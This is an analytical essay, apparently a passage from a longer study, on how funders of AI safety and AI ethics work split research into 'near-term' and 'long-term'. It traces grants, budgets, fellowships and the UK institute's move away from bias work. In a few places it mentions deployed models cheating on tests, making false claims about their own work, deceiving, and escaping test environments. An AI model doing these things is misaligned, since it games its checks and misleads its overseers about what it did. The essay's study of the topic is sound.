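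*$2 Million Donated to Keep Artificial General Intelligence Beneficial and Robust* (Conn, 2018) lists the winning projects, which fit the new rule. Allan Dafoe received $276,000 for research on governing AI, and Marcus Hutter received the same amount for a mathematical study of how to control a universal AI. Stefano Ermon won grants in both rounds, in 2015 for methods of reasoning that would make self-driving cars and similar systems more reliable, and in 2018 for work on value alignment among several learning agents. He may have changed subjects to get funding or because his interests changed.

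It is harder to show that the label distorted the institute's priorities. In both rounds, the institute wanted to fund research that conventional funders would not support. If other funders were concentrating on current systems, a donor with the institute's values had good reason to choose AGI, whatever the label. The rule also depended on capability rather than on a date. Anthony Aguirre, one of the institute's founders, thought the necessary breakthroughs might take 50 years or much less.

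But the institute gave no figures for its claim about other funders, and "short-term issues" covered very different kinds of work. A study of why a neural network fails on unfamiliar images could help with both current products and AGI. An applicant in 2018 had to prove the connection to AGI, and reviewers had to judge it without an AGI to examine. Some useful research on robustness could easily have failed that test.

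### Why Open Philanthropy chose advanced AI

Open Philanthropy, which renamed itself Coefficient Giving in 2025, became by far the largest funder of work on risks from advanced AI. Its 2015 *Potential Risks from Advanced Artificial Intelligence* gave two reasons for looking into the subject: the stakes might be very high, and few philanthropists were paying attention. MIRI and the Future of Humanity Institute, the two best-known organisations in the field, then had annual budgets of about $1 million each.

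The foundation considered two kinds of danger in some detail: loss of control over a powerful system, and the use of AI for war or social control. It listed job losses and the legal and moral standing of machines among concerns it had "not examined closely". Its discussion of misuse began with the possibility that governments could use machine learning to search surveillance data, which did not require advanced AI.

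Distance in time also guided where the foundation looked for neglected research. In August 2015 it interviewed Peter Eckersley of the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group. Open Philanthropy's *Dr. Peter Eckersley, Chief Computer Scientist, Electronic Frontier Foundation* (2015) records that the foundation asked about security research that "might not be important in the near term", and so attracted little investment, but that could take decades and matter greatly once AI was more advanced. Using the time label as a clue to neglect is reasonable, since companies seldom pay for defences they won't need for 20 years, but searching this way would miss current problems that nobody was paying for either.

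Holden Karnofsky, who led the foundation, made a fuller case in two posts in 2016. *Some Background on Our Views Regarding Advanced Artificial Intelligence* defined transformative AI by its effects, not by a date. In *Potential Risks from Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, he judged the cause by its importance, neglectedness and chance of making progress. He was moderately confident that the probability of transformative AI within 20 years was at least 10%, and highly confident that it was at least 1%.

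These probabilities matter because Karnofsky compared causes by expected value. Suppose transformative AI and a problem that is certain to arise are equally neglected and equally easy to influence. With a 10% chance of transformative AI in the period, work on it is better only if its stakes are more than ten times as high, and with a 1% chance, more than a hundred times as high. Karnofsky thought the stakes were high enough to favor the work even at a 10% chance.

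The forecast affected how much priority advanced AI received, but not whether it received any. Karnofsky would still have made it a focus area if the chance of its arrival within 20 years had been negligible, though a less important one. He called a 20-year period "urgent" for a philanthropist because new fields and institutions take so long to build. He therefore treated a 20-year horizon as a reason to act soon, which is nearly the opposite of taking "long-term" as permission to wait. Unlike a foundation that never considers early arrival, he started his argument from the early part of the range.

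Karnofsky had once doubted that anyone could do useful work so early, because he expected future AI to be too different from the AI of the day. He changed his mind partly because it now seemed possible that transformative AI would arrive early, before the methods had changed much. Conversations about open technical problems had also persuaded him that some research was worth doing however long transformative AI took to arrive.

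He ranked the effects of automation on jobs and inequality below misuse and accidents because he expected them to develop gradually, leaving time to respond, and to be less extreme and somewhat less neglected. None of these three reasons depends on the labels "near-term" and "long-term". He also hoped the programme would help with surveillance, robotic warfare and self-driving cars, although he thought most of its importance came from transformative AI.

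In its plans for 2016, Open Philanthropy expected to recommend at least $10 million each for criminal justice reform, farm animal welfare and biosecurity, so it was not choosing future people over present ones in general. Its larger commitment to AI that year was mainly senior staff time, because Karnofsky was unsure he would find large grants to make.

On this evidence, values and forecasts explain the decision much better than labels do. But one of Karnofsky's assumptions has held up poorly. He wrote that the risks did not apply to the AI systems of the day, and that a machine might not interfere with its own reward until it was "quite sophisticated". Simple programs had already earned rewards without doing their tasks. The assumption was about capability, and Karnofsky could have made it without dividing problems by time. It may still have made research on the weaknesses of existing systems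 look less relevant than it was.

### How large the money became

Campos and Schiff report that Open Philanthropy had given $330 million to reduce extreme risks from AI by 2023. Some in the AI safety community disputed the value of one grant, $30 million to OpenAI, saying that it had accelerated the technology whose dangers the foundation feared. Defenders replied that OpenAI would have found the money elsewhere, and that the grant may have bought some influence over how seriously the company took safety. The dispute shows that a grant's category is a poor guide to its effect.

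Spending then grew quickly. Manifund's *AI Safety Funder Bulletin* (2026), compiled by a platform for public grant proposals, counts $409 million from Coefficient Giving in 2025. This includes $324.3 million from the Navigating Transformative AI fund and $85.0 million from another fund for reducing global catastrophic risks.

| Funder | 2025 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Coefficient Giving, two funds | $409 million | $287 million listed by autumn; plan of $1 billion for catastrophic risks |
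| Longview Philanthropy | $60 million | Aim of $200 million, since removed from its website |
| Survival and Flourishing Fund | $35 million | $64 million |
| Long-Term Future Fund | $1.2 million | $0.7 million or $1.5 million, depending on the record |

The 2025 amounts in Manifund's main table total about $566 million. Coefficient Giving accounts for 72% of this, so its criteria matter far more than the names of smaller funds. The Long-Term Future Fund, whose name has attracted much of the attention, accounts for about 0.2%.

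All these figures are approximate. In the two weeks before 1 October 2026, the 2025 total for Coefficient Giving's catastrophic risks fund fell from $97.0 million to $85.0 million, apparently because staff changed the dates or categories of some grants. Coefficient Giving has said it committed $351 million to technical safety, security and field-building in 2025, which is more than the total for all of Navigating Transformative AI in its public list.

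Some very large grants are missing from the public list. Manifund reports $160 million for an organisation called Resolution, more than $70 million over two years for Redwood Research, and $10 million for a new institute led by the mathematician Jacob Tsimerman. These total at least $240 million, about as much as the list shows for Navigating Transformative AI in 2026 so far. Estimates of each subject's share of funding could therefore be badly wrong if they use only the published grants.

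Money can also be counted twice when one funder's grantee makes grants of its own. Coefficient Giving gave $25.6 million over three years to BlueDot Impact, a training organisation that also makes grants. If BlueDot passes some of this to a researcher, a total across all funders can include both payments. Dustin Moskovitz is one of the main donors behind Coefficient Giving and also funds the Survival and Flourishing Fund, so counting funders overstates how many people independently decide what matters.

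### The end of the Long-Term Future Fund

The Long-Term Future Fund began in 2017 as a project of the Centre for Effective Altruism, a charity within a movement that looks for the most effective ways to do good. It pooled donations and made more than 820 grants worth just under $35 million, averaging about $43,000. Its remit was broadly longtermist, so it could support work on pandemics or nuclear war as well as on AI, but it came to concentrate on AI risk during its last few years. It kept its name even though many people no longer expected advanced AI to be far away.

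In August 2026 the managers of the Long-Term Future Fund announced that it would close, and EA Funds, the organisation responsible for it, started the Transformative AI Fund. *Closing the LTFF, Spending Down Funds, and a New AI Fund* mostly gives reasons other than concern about time labels, although the new name refers to capability rather than distance in time, as critics of those labels had wanted.

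Few funders made grants for AI safety in 2017, but by 2026 many did, and the managers believed they could do more good elsewhere. Oliver Habryka, for example, had just started Lightcone Commons, a platform through which several donors fund projects together. For legal reasons, grants to individuals, companies and projects close to politics also took a lot of time and created risks for the Centre for Effective Altruism. In the announcement, one manager described gradually limiting the grants considered to those the centre could handle.

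That manager therefore ended up funding different projects from those they would have chosen on their own judgement. This resembles a distortion, but a charity's legal position caused it.

When the managers discussed the fund's name, their concern was reputation. They thought the fund's record reflected the judgement of particular people, and that a new team should earn its own reputation under a new name. They may have had other motives, and the new name does describe the grants more accurately, but the announcement includes no complaint that "long-term" had misled donors or applicants.

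The fund was also shrinking before it changed its name. By Manifund's figures, it gave $5 million to $6 million a year through 2024 but only $1.2 million in 2025, and the number of grants fell from between 100 and 200 a year to 20. The label could have caused this decline by driving donors away, but the decline could also have happened because the managers had less time for the fund or applicants had other sources of funding. The managers' account fits these last two explanations better.

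Replacing the old fund changed which projects were eligible. EA Funds' *Transformative AI Fund* describes grants for reducing catastrophic risks from AI, with a smaller number for subjects such as artificial sentience. For now, the fund pays for work on pandemics and nuclear weapons only where they overlap with AI. Someone studying how to detect a new virus without AI could have applied to the old fund on longtermist grounds but would not be eligible for the new one. AI projects lost little from the change because they already received most of the money.

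It also interrupted some donations. Giving What We Can's *Our plans for the Risks and Resilience Fund* explains that this fund had relied on the Long-Term Future Fund and one other fund to choose its grants. Giving What We Can, which evaluates funds for donors, decided that its old evaluation could not apply to a fund with a different scope and team. It planned to hold at least part of the donations it received from October 2026 onward until it had finished new evaluations. The delay was a real drawback, but it came from changing the team and scope, and a new name alone would probably not have caused it.

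### New names and old subjects

The second fund Giving What We Can had relied on was the Emerging Challenges Fund, run by Longview Philanthropy, which advises wealthy donors. Longview is closing it too, after a last round of grants in late 2026. Longview's remaining public funds, the Frontier AI Fund and the Nuclear Weapons Policy Fund, have more specific names. These separate funds let donors choose between AI and nuclear weapons without first deciding whether either is a long-term concern.

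Coefficient Giving, formerly Open Philanthropy, has changed the name of its AI programme, but both names describe capability. In its review of the 2015 grant to the Future of Life Institute, it called the programme "Potential Risks from Advanced Artificial Intelligence". A decade later, most of its published AI grants came under "Navigating Transformative AI". "Advanced" is relative and could mean anything better than today's systems, while "transformative" refers to a system's effects. Neither name includes a date, so a shorter timeline would not make either obsolete.

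The Survival and Flourishing Fund, set up in 2019 to distribute money from Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype and of the Future of Life Institute, used yet another division. It split its main round of 2026 into Main, Freedom and Fairness tracks. By Manifund's account, it recommended $63.13 million in all:

- **Freedom:** $31.22 million, although the fund had expected to give $2 million to $4 million
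- **Main:** $13.49 million
- **Fairness:** $8.02 million
- **An average of the evaluators' judgements:** $10.40 million

The word "Fairness" in the name is not enough to show that money for advanced-AI risk work (research or advocacy on severe harms from more capable systems) had begun to go to the AI ethics community. The word has many meanings, and most of the fund's grants are still for reducing existential risk from AI. If some of the $8.02 million paid for research on discrimination, that would break with the earlier pattern, but finding out requires examining each grant.

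Tallinn's priorities are better evidence that the old division between short-term and long-term topics has weakened. They include liability laws, labelling requirements, certification of data centres, off-switches and limits on the speed of AI development. Russell and colleagues had listed liability as a short-term topic. Tallinn supports it as one of several ways to restrain advanced AI, a purpose they had classed as long-term.

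### Whether grants followed the evidence

Once commercial models started cheating on tests and making false claims about their own work, funders had a reason to pay for research on them. Campos and Schiff report that the wish to address current technology has driven much grantmaking on large language models, including interpretability work on the most advanced systems. Longview's Frontier AI Fund supported 18 organisations in its first nine months, from December 2024 to September 2025. The Survival and Flourishing Fund has announced a prize of $5 million to $20 million for inspections between leading AI companies, aimed at problems such as leaks and systems escaping test environments.

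These examples are consistent with funders learning from what models did, but there are other explanations. Researchers could experiment on language models, which made empirical proposals easier to write and judge even before the models misbehaved. Funders could also have responded to the publicity around ChatGPT's release in late 2022 and the public warnings of 2023, without any new evidence of deception or reward hacking. Campos and Schiff describe a large shift towards policy after those events.

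At least 18 of the 37 projects in the first round, in 2015, concerned current systems, and the institute turned away from such projects in its next round. This is also a reason not to describe the change as a simple move from distant problems to current ones. Funding for more theoretical work has continued too. In 2015 MIRI's Benja Fallenstein received $250,000, partly to study corrigibility, or whether a machine lets people correct it. In 2026 a small fund devoted to corrigibility awarded $132,000 to eight of more than 100 applicants in its first round.

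A better test would be to classify every grant from 2015 onwards by the systems it studied, then compare the timing of any shift in funding with the first reports of each behaviour. If money for research on deception rose only after deployed models began to deceive people, that would suggest funders had been waiting for evidence. If it rose as soon as capable models were available, convenience would be the more likely reason. Some grants are unpublished or re-dated, so either result would be uncertain.

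### Work that was refused or never requested

Most of the largest funders don't choose from an open pool of applications. Coefficient Giving and Longview usually find grants through their own research, although both sometimes invite proposals. They may never hear of a researcher outside their networks. This could separate the two communities even without time labels, because funders that look for projects among acquaintances will tend to find people who already share their concerns.

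In September 2026, Coefficient Giving invited founders to propose new AI safety organisations. It automatically removes submissions unrelated to catastrophic risks from AI, so it selects by severity. A plan to audit lending algorithms for bias would presumably be removed, while a plan to stop models from helping to make biological weapons could pass, even though both concern models already in use. Foundations that fund work on present harms might accept the first plan, so its exclusion here does not by itself show that it would go unfunded.

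Funders refuse some applications for reasons unrelated to time or severity. The organisation that runs the Survival and Flourishing Fund's grant process admitted in 2026 that it had not processed some applications its evaluators recommended, because it did not want to recommend work that would foreseeably "inflame and coarsen" public discussion of AI. It also consulted a panel of outside organisations on 30 to 35 disputed proposals. Someone who saw only the final list of grants could mistake any of these decisions for a judgement about which problems matter.

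Rejected applications would help separate the possible causes, but funders rarely publish them. The Future of Life Institute turned down about 263 applicants in 2015 and 171 in 2018. If reviewers in 2018 rejected excellent proposals on robustness only because the link to AGI was weak, that would be good evidence that the new rule mattered, and the reviewers' comments might show how far the phrase "short-term" had influenced them. Even a complete archive would leave out researchers who didn't apply because the call was limited to AGI.

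## Money for work on present harms, and whether it was crowded out

Work on present harms had its own donors, some of whom started only a little later than those funding work on advanced AI. In January 2017 the Ethics and Governance of Artificial Intelligence Fund opened with $27 million. GeekWire reported that LinkedIn co-founder Reid Hoffman and the Omidyar Network, the eBay founder's philanthropy, were giving $10 million each. The Knight Foundation gave $5 million, and the Hewlett Foundation and the investor James Pallotta gave $1 million each. According to MIT Media Lab's *Ethics and Governance of Artificial Intelligence Fund commits $7.6M*, the first awards concentrated on the media, criminal justice and autonomous vehicles.

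The Chronicle of Philanthropy's *Foundations Seek to Advance A.I. for Good* (2023) reports several later totals. A joint initiative of the MIT Media Lab and Harvard's Berkman Klein Center received $26 million from the same donors, except Pallotta, between 2017 and 2022, roughly $4 million to $5 million a year. Timnit Gebru, whom Google had pushed out, founded the Distributed AI Research Institute (DAIR) in 2021 with $3.7 million from the Ford, MacArthur, Rockefeller and Open Society foundations and the Kapor Center. The Algorithmic Justice League, Joy Buolamwini's campaign against bias in facial recognition and other systems, received at least $1.9 million from Ford, MacArthur, Rockefeller, Sloan and Mozilla. In May 2023 the Knight Foundation promised $30 million for a technology ethics institute at Georgetown University.

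Donors gave more to projects that put AI to good use. Eric Schmidt, the former head of Google, and Wendy Schmidt had committed $125 million to AI research through their philanthropy, which in 2022 announced another $148 million to help young scientists apply AI.

The US National Science Foundation (NSF), which funds university research, ran a fairness programme with Amazon. Each partner intended to contribute about $10 million over three years, according to Nextgov's *How NSF and Amazon Are Collectively Tackling Artificial Intelligence-Based Bias* (2021), and Amazon had no part in choosing the projects. NSF's *NSF and Amazon continue collaboration that strengthens and supports fairness* lists the last 13 awards, worth up to $9.5 million. A team at Bowling Green State University proposed to make the risk scores used in juvenile justice fairer and easier to understand. Another, at the University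 of Illinois, worked on speech recognition for a wider range of speakers, which is close to an experiment that Amodei and colleagues had proposed as safety research.

### Humanity AI

In October 2025 ten American foundations announced Humanity AI, a plan to spend $500 million over five years. They include MacArthur, Ford, Mellon, Mozilla, Packard and the Omidyar Network. They chose five subjects: democracy, education, humanities and culture, labour and the economy, and security. The partners make their own grants in line with the plan, and Rockefeller Philanthropy Advisors manages a pooled fund for them.

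The pooled fund made its first grants on 12 May 2026, according to Mellon Foundation's *Humanity AI Announces More Than $18 Million in New Grants* (2026). Ford Foundation's *Humanity AI Announces More Than $18 Million in New Grants* also lists the recipients and amounts. Ten organisations, including the AI Now Institute, DAIR and the Partnership on AI, received $500,000 each. Another $3 million went to a project led by the research institute Data & Society, which will hold meetings in public libraries about how communities can influence AI. These grants totalled $8 million, and the fund set aside a further $10 million for an open call.

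Humanity AI (2026) opened the call in September to community-led projects in education, labour and culture. A statistician's project to measure bias in lending would have trouble qualifying, although the partners had listed automated credit decisions under their security heading.

The $18 million is less than 4% of the promised total. Much of the rest will be spread across the partners' own grant lists, where it will be hard to tell new grants from those the foundations would have made anyway. The partners call the money "new investments", but Ford and MacArthur, at least, had funded this kind of work for years.

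### How the totals compare

Humanity AI's $500 million comes to $100 million a year if spread evenly over five years. Coefficient Giving, the largest funder of work on advanced AI, gave about four times as much in 2025. The exact ratio depends on which total reported by Manifund one uses.

| Coefficient Giving in 2025 | Amount | Multiple of Humanity AI's yearly average |
|---|---|---|
| Grants from its two relevant funds | $409 million | 4.1 |
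| Its own figure for technical safety, security and field-building | $351 million | 3.5 |
| Grants from Navigating Transformative AI only | $324 million | 3.2 |

These amounts aren't directly comparable. Humanity AI's is one-fifth of its planned total, while Coefficient Giving's are grants or commitments from a single year. Humanity AI also pays for projects that few people would call research or advocacy on AI's harms. For example, one of its first grants went to Kinfolk Tech, which uses art and technology to change how people remember the past. Similarly, the $409 million includes a fund for global catastrophic risks in general.

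Both totals also leave out other donors. Knight, Rockefeller and Open Society funded present-harm work but are not among Humanity AI's ten founding partners, and Coefficient Giving is only one of many funders concerned with advanced AI.

Even perfectly matched categories would not show that one field's money had displaced the other's. In an invented example, annual funding for present-harm work grows from $40 million to $100 million over five years, while funding for advanced-AI risk work grows from $100 million to $400 million. The gap widens from $60 million to $300 million and the present-harm share falls from 29% to 20%, but present-harm funding more than doubles. Crowding out happened only if donors would have given present-harm work more than $100 million had advanced-AI risk work received less.

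The gap may still matter even if neither field took anything from the other. A field with four times the money can hire more people and publish more, and someone who thinks bias deserves equal funding has a reason to object to the donors' priorities.

### Whether there was a fixed pie

Krakovna's 2018 argument that AI research does not compete for a fixed pool of money depends on what donors would otherwise have done. If Musk and Open Philanthropy would never have paid for research on bias or privacy, their gifts, however large, took no money from that research.

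Coefficient Giving's later spending fits this argument. AI safety is one of about a dozen causes it supports, and in 2025 it directed more than $1 billion across all of them, according to Manifund. If it had cut its AI budget, the money would most likely have gone to its other causes, such as malaria prevention, rather than to research on unfair algorithms. Its AI safety funding may well have crowded something out, but probably not work on present harms.

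The argument is weaker for undecided donors. A newly rich engineer who worries about AI in general might give to either field, and the one whose advocates make their case first could receive money that would otherwise have gone to the other. Krakovna was describing a few committed donors in a very small field, and many more people have started giving since.

It also does not cover money that didn't come from private donations. A science agency divides a limited public budget among many subjects. A company sets a total budget for research into AI's harms, and a manager who wants a new safety team may have to take posts from elsewhere. A ministry has a limited number of officials who understand the technology. Their time may be the scarcest of these resources, because a finance minister can add £10 million to a budget in an afternoon, but finding and training people who can test an advanced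 model takes much longer.

Crowding out could show up in grant records in several ways. One funder might move money from work on present harms to work on advanced AI. Present-harm grants might fall across many funders as safety grants rose. Or an agency that paid for both might cut one to fund the other.

### Funders that changed course or paid for both

At least one funder, the Future of Life Institute, moved money away from work on current systems when it limited its second grant round to AGI. The amount was small, since only about $3 million of its first round had clearly concerned current systems. If the institute was right that other funders were already paying for work on short-term issues, that work had other support when the institute left.

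The Future of Life Institute has since returned to some present harms. In March 2026 it announced a partnership with Florida's state agencies to train crisis counsellors and create a form for reporting harm from AI companion apps. Manifund reports that the institute's 2025 grants totalled $7.08 million, of which $1.95 million went to IASEAI, an association for "safe and ethical" AI whose name combines the terms the two communities usually use.

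The OpenAI Foundation, a nonprofit that owns a large stake in the company OpenAI, funds both community causes and AI safety from one budget. It launched a $50 million fund for community organisations in 2025 and gave a second $50 million to 163 of them in 2026 (OpenAI Foundation, *Supporting Communities*, 2026). Over the same period it built up a separate programme covering the safety of AI models, defences against cyberattacks and biological threats, and AI's effects on young people. By June 2026 it was preparing more than $130 million in grants for that programme.

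The community fund stayed the same size while safety funding grew from almost nothing. But the fund is a poor measure of funding for present-harm work, since it mainly helps charities, arts groups and local newsrooms explore how AI could be useful to them. Two rounds are also too few to show what the foundation will do when it has to choose between safety and present-harm work.

### Whether present-harm grants fell

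Announced grants show no general fall in money for work on present harms. In July 2023, after the release of ChatGPT and the public warnings that followed, The Chronicle of Philanthropy reported "an uptick in grants" for AI and found that much of the giving was for "ethical A.I." or for using technology for good. Money for work on advanced AI was growing too. In 2025, the foundations behind Humanity AI announced their $500 million and Coefficient Giving gave its $409 million.

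This pattern counts against the idea that money simply moved from one field to the other, and it fits Häggström's suggestion that attention to one can enlarge the pool for both. But ChatGPT alone could have increased both kinds of giving, and present-harm grants might have grown even faster without the competition.

Announcements are also biased towards growth, because foundations usually publicise new programmes and seldom announce when old ones lapse. A better test would track the same foundations' grants from year to year. American private foundations have to list their grants in public tax returns, so this is possible, but it would take patience, and a researcher would first have to decide which grants to count. A grant that pays a newspaper to investigate facial recognition, for example, could be classed as AI ethics, journalism or civil rights.

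### A shared budget in Washington

The timing at the National Science Foundation (NSF) looks more suspicious. It made its last fairness awards with Amazon in 2022, and in February 2023 it invited proposals for a new AI safety programme, *Safe Learning-Enabled Systems*. The programme offered $20 million over two years, in partnership with Open Philanthropy and Good Ventures, the foundation of Cari Tuna and Dustin Moskovitz. One of the three NSF divisions responsible for it was Information and Intelligent Systems, whose deputy director had spoken on behalf of the fairness programme a year earlier.

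The fairness programme did not end to make room for the safety programme. Nextgov reported in February 2021, two years before the safety programme opened, that the fairness programme would run for three years. The NSF may have chosen not to renew it, or Amazon may have lost interest.

The sums also limit how much money could have moved from fairness to safety. The NSF's half of the fairness partnership with Amazon came to about $3.3 million a year. If the safety programme's $20 million included Open Philanthropy's $5 million and no other outside gifts, the NSF paid $15 million, or $7.5 million a year. Moving all of its money from the Amazon partnership would then have covered only 44% of that. NSF officials had also said that the agency was funding fairness research before the partnership began, so total fairness funding need not have fallen when it ended.

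But the programme shows how a private gift can influence public spending. On these figures, the NSF contributed three dollars for every dollar from Open Philanthropy, compared with the one it had contributed for every dollar from Amazon. A donor who would never have funded fairness research could still reduce the money available for it by persuading an agency to spend its own money on something else. Whether that happened here depends on how the NSF would otherwise have spent the $15 million, much of which might have gone to computer science unrelated to either field.

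The awards also fit poorly into the near-term and long-term categories. Open Philanthropy filed its gift under risks from advanced AI, but the first 11 projects included work on self-driving cars and electric power systems. The National Science Foundation's *NSF invests $10.9M in the development of safe artificial intelligence technologies* describes these projects. One team, from UCLA and the University of Illinois, hoped to prevent bias and discrimination as well as unexpected failures. The title of a Harvard project on generative AI included both time labels, "Near and Long Term". Counting grants by donor would therefore classify Open Philanthropy's share of this money as advanced-AI spending, even though much of it would count as work on current systems if classified by project.

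A fairness researcher could have applied, since the NSF named criminal justice among the possible uses. But every proposal had to define safety precisely and explain how to establish it with evidence or proof. This requirement would suit a researcher who wanted to limit a classifier's error rate for each racial group much better than one who wanted to observe how judges use its scores.

### The British institute drops bias

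The British government brought work on near-term and long-term risks into one organisation in November 2023, when it founded the AI Safety Institute. *Introducing the AI Safety Institute* (2023), by the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology, describes four kinds of tests planned for advanced models: tests for harm to society, loss of control, the strength of a model's safeguards, and dangerous uses such as weapons development. The tests for harm to society would cover privacy, biased outputs and "systemic discrimination", among other things. The department also expected the institute's research to support both "short and long-term" governance.

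On 14 February 2025 Peter Kyle, the minister responsible, renamed the UK's AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute. The government announced in *Tackling AI security risks to unleash growth and deliver Plan for Change* that the institute "will not focus on bias or freedom of speech". It would concentrate on risks with security implications, including chemical and biological weapons, cyberattacks, fraud and child sexual abuse. A new team would study criminal misuse with the Home Office.

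Kyle said that the institute's work "won't change". Ten days later, in a statement published as UK Parliament's *AI Security Institute* (2025), he added that the new name better reflected the priorities the team had "always focussed on". That is hard to reconcile with the 2023 plan, but it could still be true of what the staff did, because the plan only described what early tests would "likely" cover. If the institute had hardly begun to test for bias, it dropped a planned task and few people had to stop work they were already doing. A list of the bias tests it ran before February 2025 would settle the question.

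Critics assumed the change was real. Michael Birtwistle of the Ada Lovelace Institute, which studies the social effects of data and AI, said he was "deeply concerned", according to The Independent's *Experts ‘deeply concerned’ as Government agency drops focus on bias in AI*. The AI Now Institute objected to the partnership with a defence laboratory and argued in its *AI Now Statement on the UK AI Safety Institute Transition* that advanced models have weaknesses that could themselves threaten national security.

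The AI Security Institute dropped bias because ministers did not count it as a security risk, and they could have made the same decision if nobody had used the words "near-term" and "long-term". The government did not divide the work by time. Fraud and child abuse images are present harms, and the institute gained staff to study them on the day it dropped bias. In a letter to the chair of a parliamentary committee, Kyle (2025) also wanted attention to the security risks "of today" and of "tomorrow". The institute later set up a team on society's resilience to AI, citing chatbots that had influenced young people towards self-harm.

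It is less clear whether bias research lost money. Kyle told the committee that his department was still addressing bias through its Fairness Innovation Challenge, which supports technical and social remedies for discrimination, and through work on checking AI systems before organisations adopt them. Those projects may be useful, but they don't obviously replace a state laboratory that tests the most advanced models for bias before their release. Moving bias research elsewhere in the department could therefore have reduced the expertise available for it, even if its budget stayed the same.

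The two subjects may no longer share a department either. According to the UK government's *Machinery of Government changes*, a new prime minister moved the institute to the Cabinet Office in July 2026 and divided the old department's functions among several others. Online safety and misinformation went to the department for culture and media.

They can still compete for the Treasury's money. In October 2026 the chancellor promised the institute an extra £120 million and announced £10 million a year for research on how AI will change jobs, according to HM Treasury's *Chancellor unveils Britain's ambitious plan for AI* (2026). The same package included £165 million for defences against biological threats. The Treasury could have spent any of these sums on another subject, unlike a donor who cares about only one. But research on jobs, which Russell and colleagues had classed as short-term,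 gained new money alongside safety. Finding out whether cuts to bias research funded any of the institute's growth would require the Fairness Innovation Challenge's budget for each year before and after February 2025.

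## Hiring, training and the organisation of teams

Donors concerned with advanced AI funded people as well as projects, and several included a time label in their criteria for selecting trainees. Companies seldom labelled their teams this way. Any effect of the labels on careers should therefore be clearest in the fellowships and grants that brought people into the field.

### Fellowships for doctoral students

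In 2018 Open Philanthropy chose seven doctoral students from more than 180 applicants for the first class of its AI fellowship. According to Open Philanthropy's *Open Phil AI Fellowship — 2018 Class*, it selected them for academic excellence, technical knowledge, careful reasoning and an interest in making the "long-term, large-scale impacts of AI" central to their research.

The foundation kept this criterion as competition grew. Open Philanthropy's *Open Phil AI Fellowship* reports that the foundation chose four of 397 applicants in 2021, or about one in 99, compared with about one in 26 in 2018. *Open Phil AI Fellowship — 2022 Class* gives the same criterion for that year's eleven fellows. With so few places, even a slight preference for applicants who shared the foundation's interest could have decided who was chosen.

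Not all of the first fellows worked on distant problems. Aditi Raghunathan wanted to make machine-learning systems provably reliable and fair. Felix Berkenkamp studied how robots could learn safely in the real world, and Noam Brown had built the first program to beat top players at no-limit poker. The label described the students' interests and left them free to choose their subjects. But a fairness researcher who disliked talk of the far future might never have applied, and a list of winners can't show how many such people there were.

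Open Philanthropy did advertise outside its own circle. In *Open Phil AI Fellowship*, Bergal (2021) sent the call to a mailing list for women in machine learning, using the same phrase about long-term impacts.

The foundation has since paused the fellowship. The rules in Open Philanthropy's *AI Fellowship* refer to severity instead of time, and favour research that makes advanced AI less likely to cause a global catastrophe. The rules are undated but mention Anthropic, which was founded in 2021, so the foundation may have used the time and severity descriptions at about the same time and thought them equivalent. The two would have meant different things to a student who expected a catastrophe within five years and had no particular interest in the long term.

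### Career grants and the move to BlueDot

Open Philanthropy also began to fund individuals directly in 2020, mainly for graduate study, according to *Updates to Open Phil's career development and transition*. The programme was originally called *Open Philanthropy’s Early-Career Funding for Individuals Interested in Improving the Long-Term Future*. The foundation later opened it to people at any career stage, renamed it "career development and transition funding", and added reducing global catastrophic risks to its stated aims.

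Open Philanthropy gave a longtermist definition of improving the long-term future in a footnote to *Career development and transition funding*: affecting civilisation's course over "millions of years or even longer". Someone who misread the phrase as a forecast of when problems would arise might have thought the grants were for problems that could wait.

Other programmes used similar language. Open Philanthropy ran a technology policy fellowship for people with an interest or expertise in the "long-term societal impacts" of AI and biotechnology. *The Century Fellowship*, its two-year programme, was for work that could have a lasting effect on the long-term future. It closed to applications in September 2023. The Future of Life Institute's *Fellowships*, which began in 2021, used the term "existential safety" instead. The institute is not taking applications in autumn 2026 while it reconsiders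 them.

Manifund reports that Coefficient Giving (formerly Open Philanthropy) transferred its career grants to BlueDot Impact on 4 September 2026. The two organisations had jointly assessed applications since May. The rules in Coefficient Giving's *Career development and transition funding* still mentioned the long-term future until the transfer, but those in BlueDot Impact's *Career Transition Grants* do not.

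| Rule | Coefficient Giving, mid-2026 | BlueDot Impact, November 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Purpose | Reduce global catastrophic risks or otherwise improve the long-term future | Reduce catastrophic risks from advanced AI or biological threats |
| Degrees | Graduate study was eligible | Generally no master's degrees or PhDs |
| Country | Applicants from any country | No payments to 23 countries, including China and India |
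| Time | Some grants supported part-time study | Full-time only |

The changes to degrees and countries probably matter more to applicants than the loss of the phrase "long-term future". Alexandra Souly, for example, used a Coefficient Giving grant to leave a software job at Microsoft and take a master's degree at University College London. She now tests advanced models for signs of misalignment at Britain's AI Security Institute. Cecil Abungu used a grant for a PhD in law and AI at Cambridge. Today, both would need an exception from BlueDot, although their work fits its purpose.

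BlueDot has awarded 84 of these grants, totalling $5.3 million, an average of about $63,000. It wants applicants to have already taken concrete steps, but doesn't require a conventional background in AI safety. Coefficient Giving had been particularly interested in people who had "deeply engaged" with catastrophic risk or the long-term future, which would favour those already familiar with the community's ideas.

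### MATS and 80,000 Hours

MATS, which matches new researchers with experienced mentors, grew out of the Stanford Existential Risks Initiative in the winter of 2021–22. It later became independent and added more experimental research, governance and security. Its initials first stood for "ML Alignment Theory Scholars", which described its subject, so a programme could evidently bring people into AI safety without "near-term" or "long-term" in its name.

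80,000 Hours began in Oxford in 2011, advising people on how to do the most good with their careers. Its early suggestions included taking a well-paid job and giving much of the salary to charity. Over the following years it gave more priority to the long-term future and to AI risk. In March 2025 the organisation, though known for longtermism, announced that it would concentrate on helping people make the arrival of AGI go well, largely because it thought AGI might arrive by 2030.

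The 80,000 Hours job board has stayed somewhat broader than the organisation's advice, and has listed work on pandemics and global health as well as AI. In 2024 critics asked 80,000 Hours to remove OpenAI's vacancies because they no longer trusted the company. Staff said they would keep listing safety and security jobs there but not most others. They were selecting jobs by what the work might contribute, not by whether it was labelled "near-term" or "long-term".

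These programmes also reinforced one another. Open Philanthropy referred applicants to 80,000 Hours' list of promising careers, so a student could get career advice from one organisation and apply to the other for funding to follow it. Bryce Cai, a chemist who had co-founded a biology software company, decided to work on AI safety partly after reading 80,000 Hours. His grant from Open Philanthropy let him take an internship that became a full-time job testing whether AI agents can design proteins.

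### How the safety community recruited

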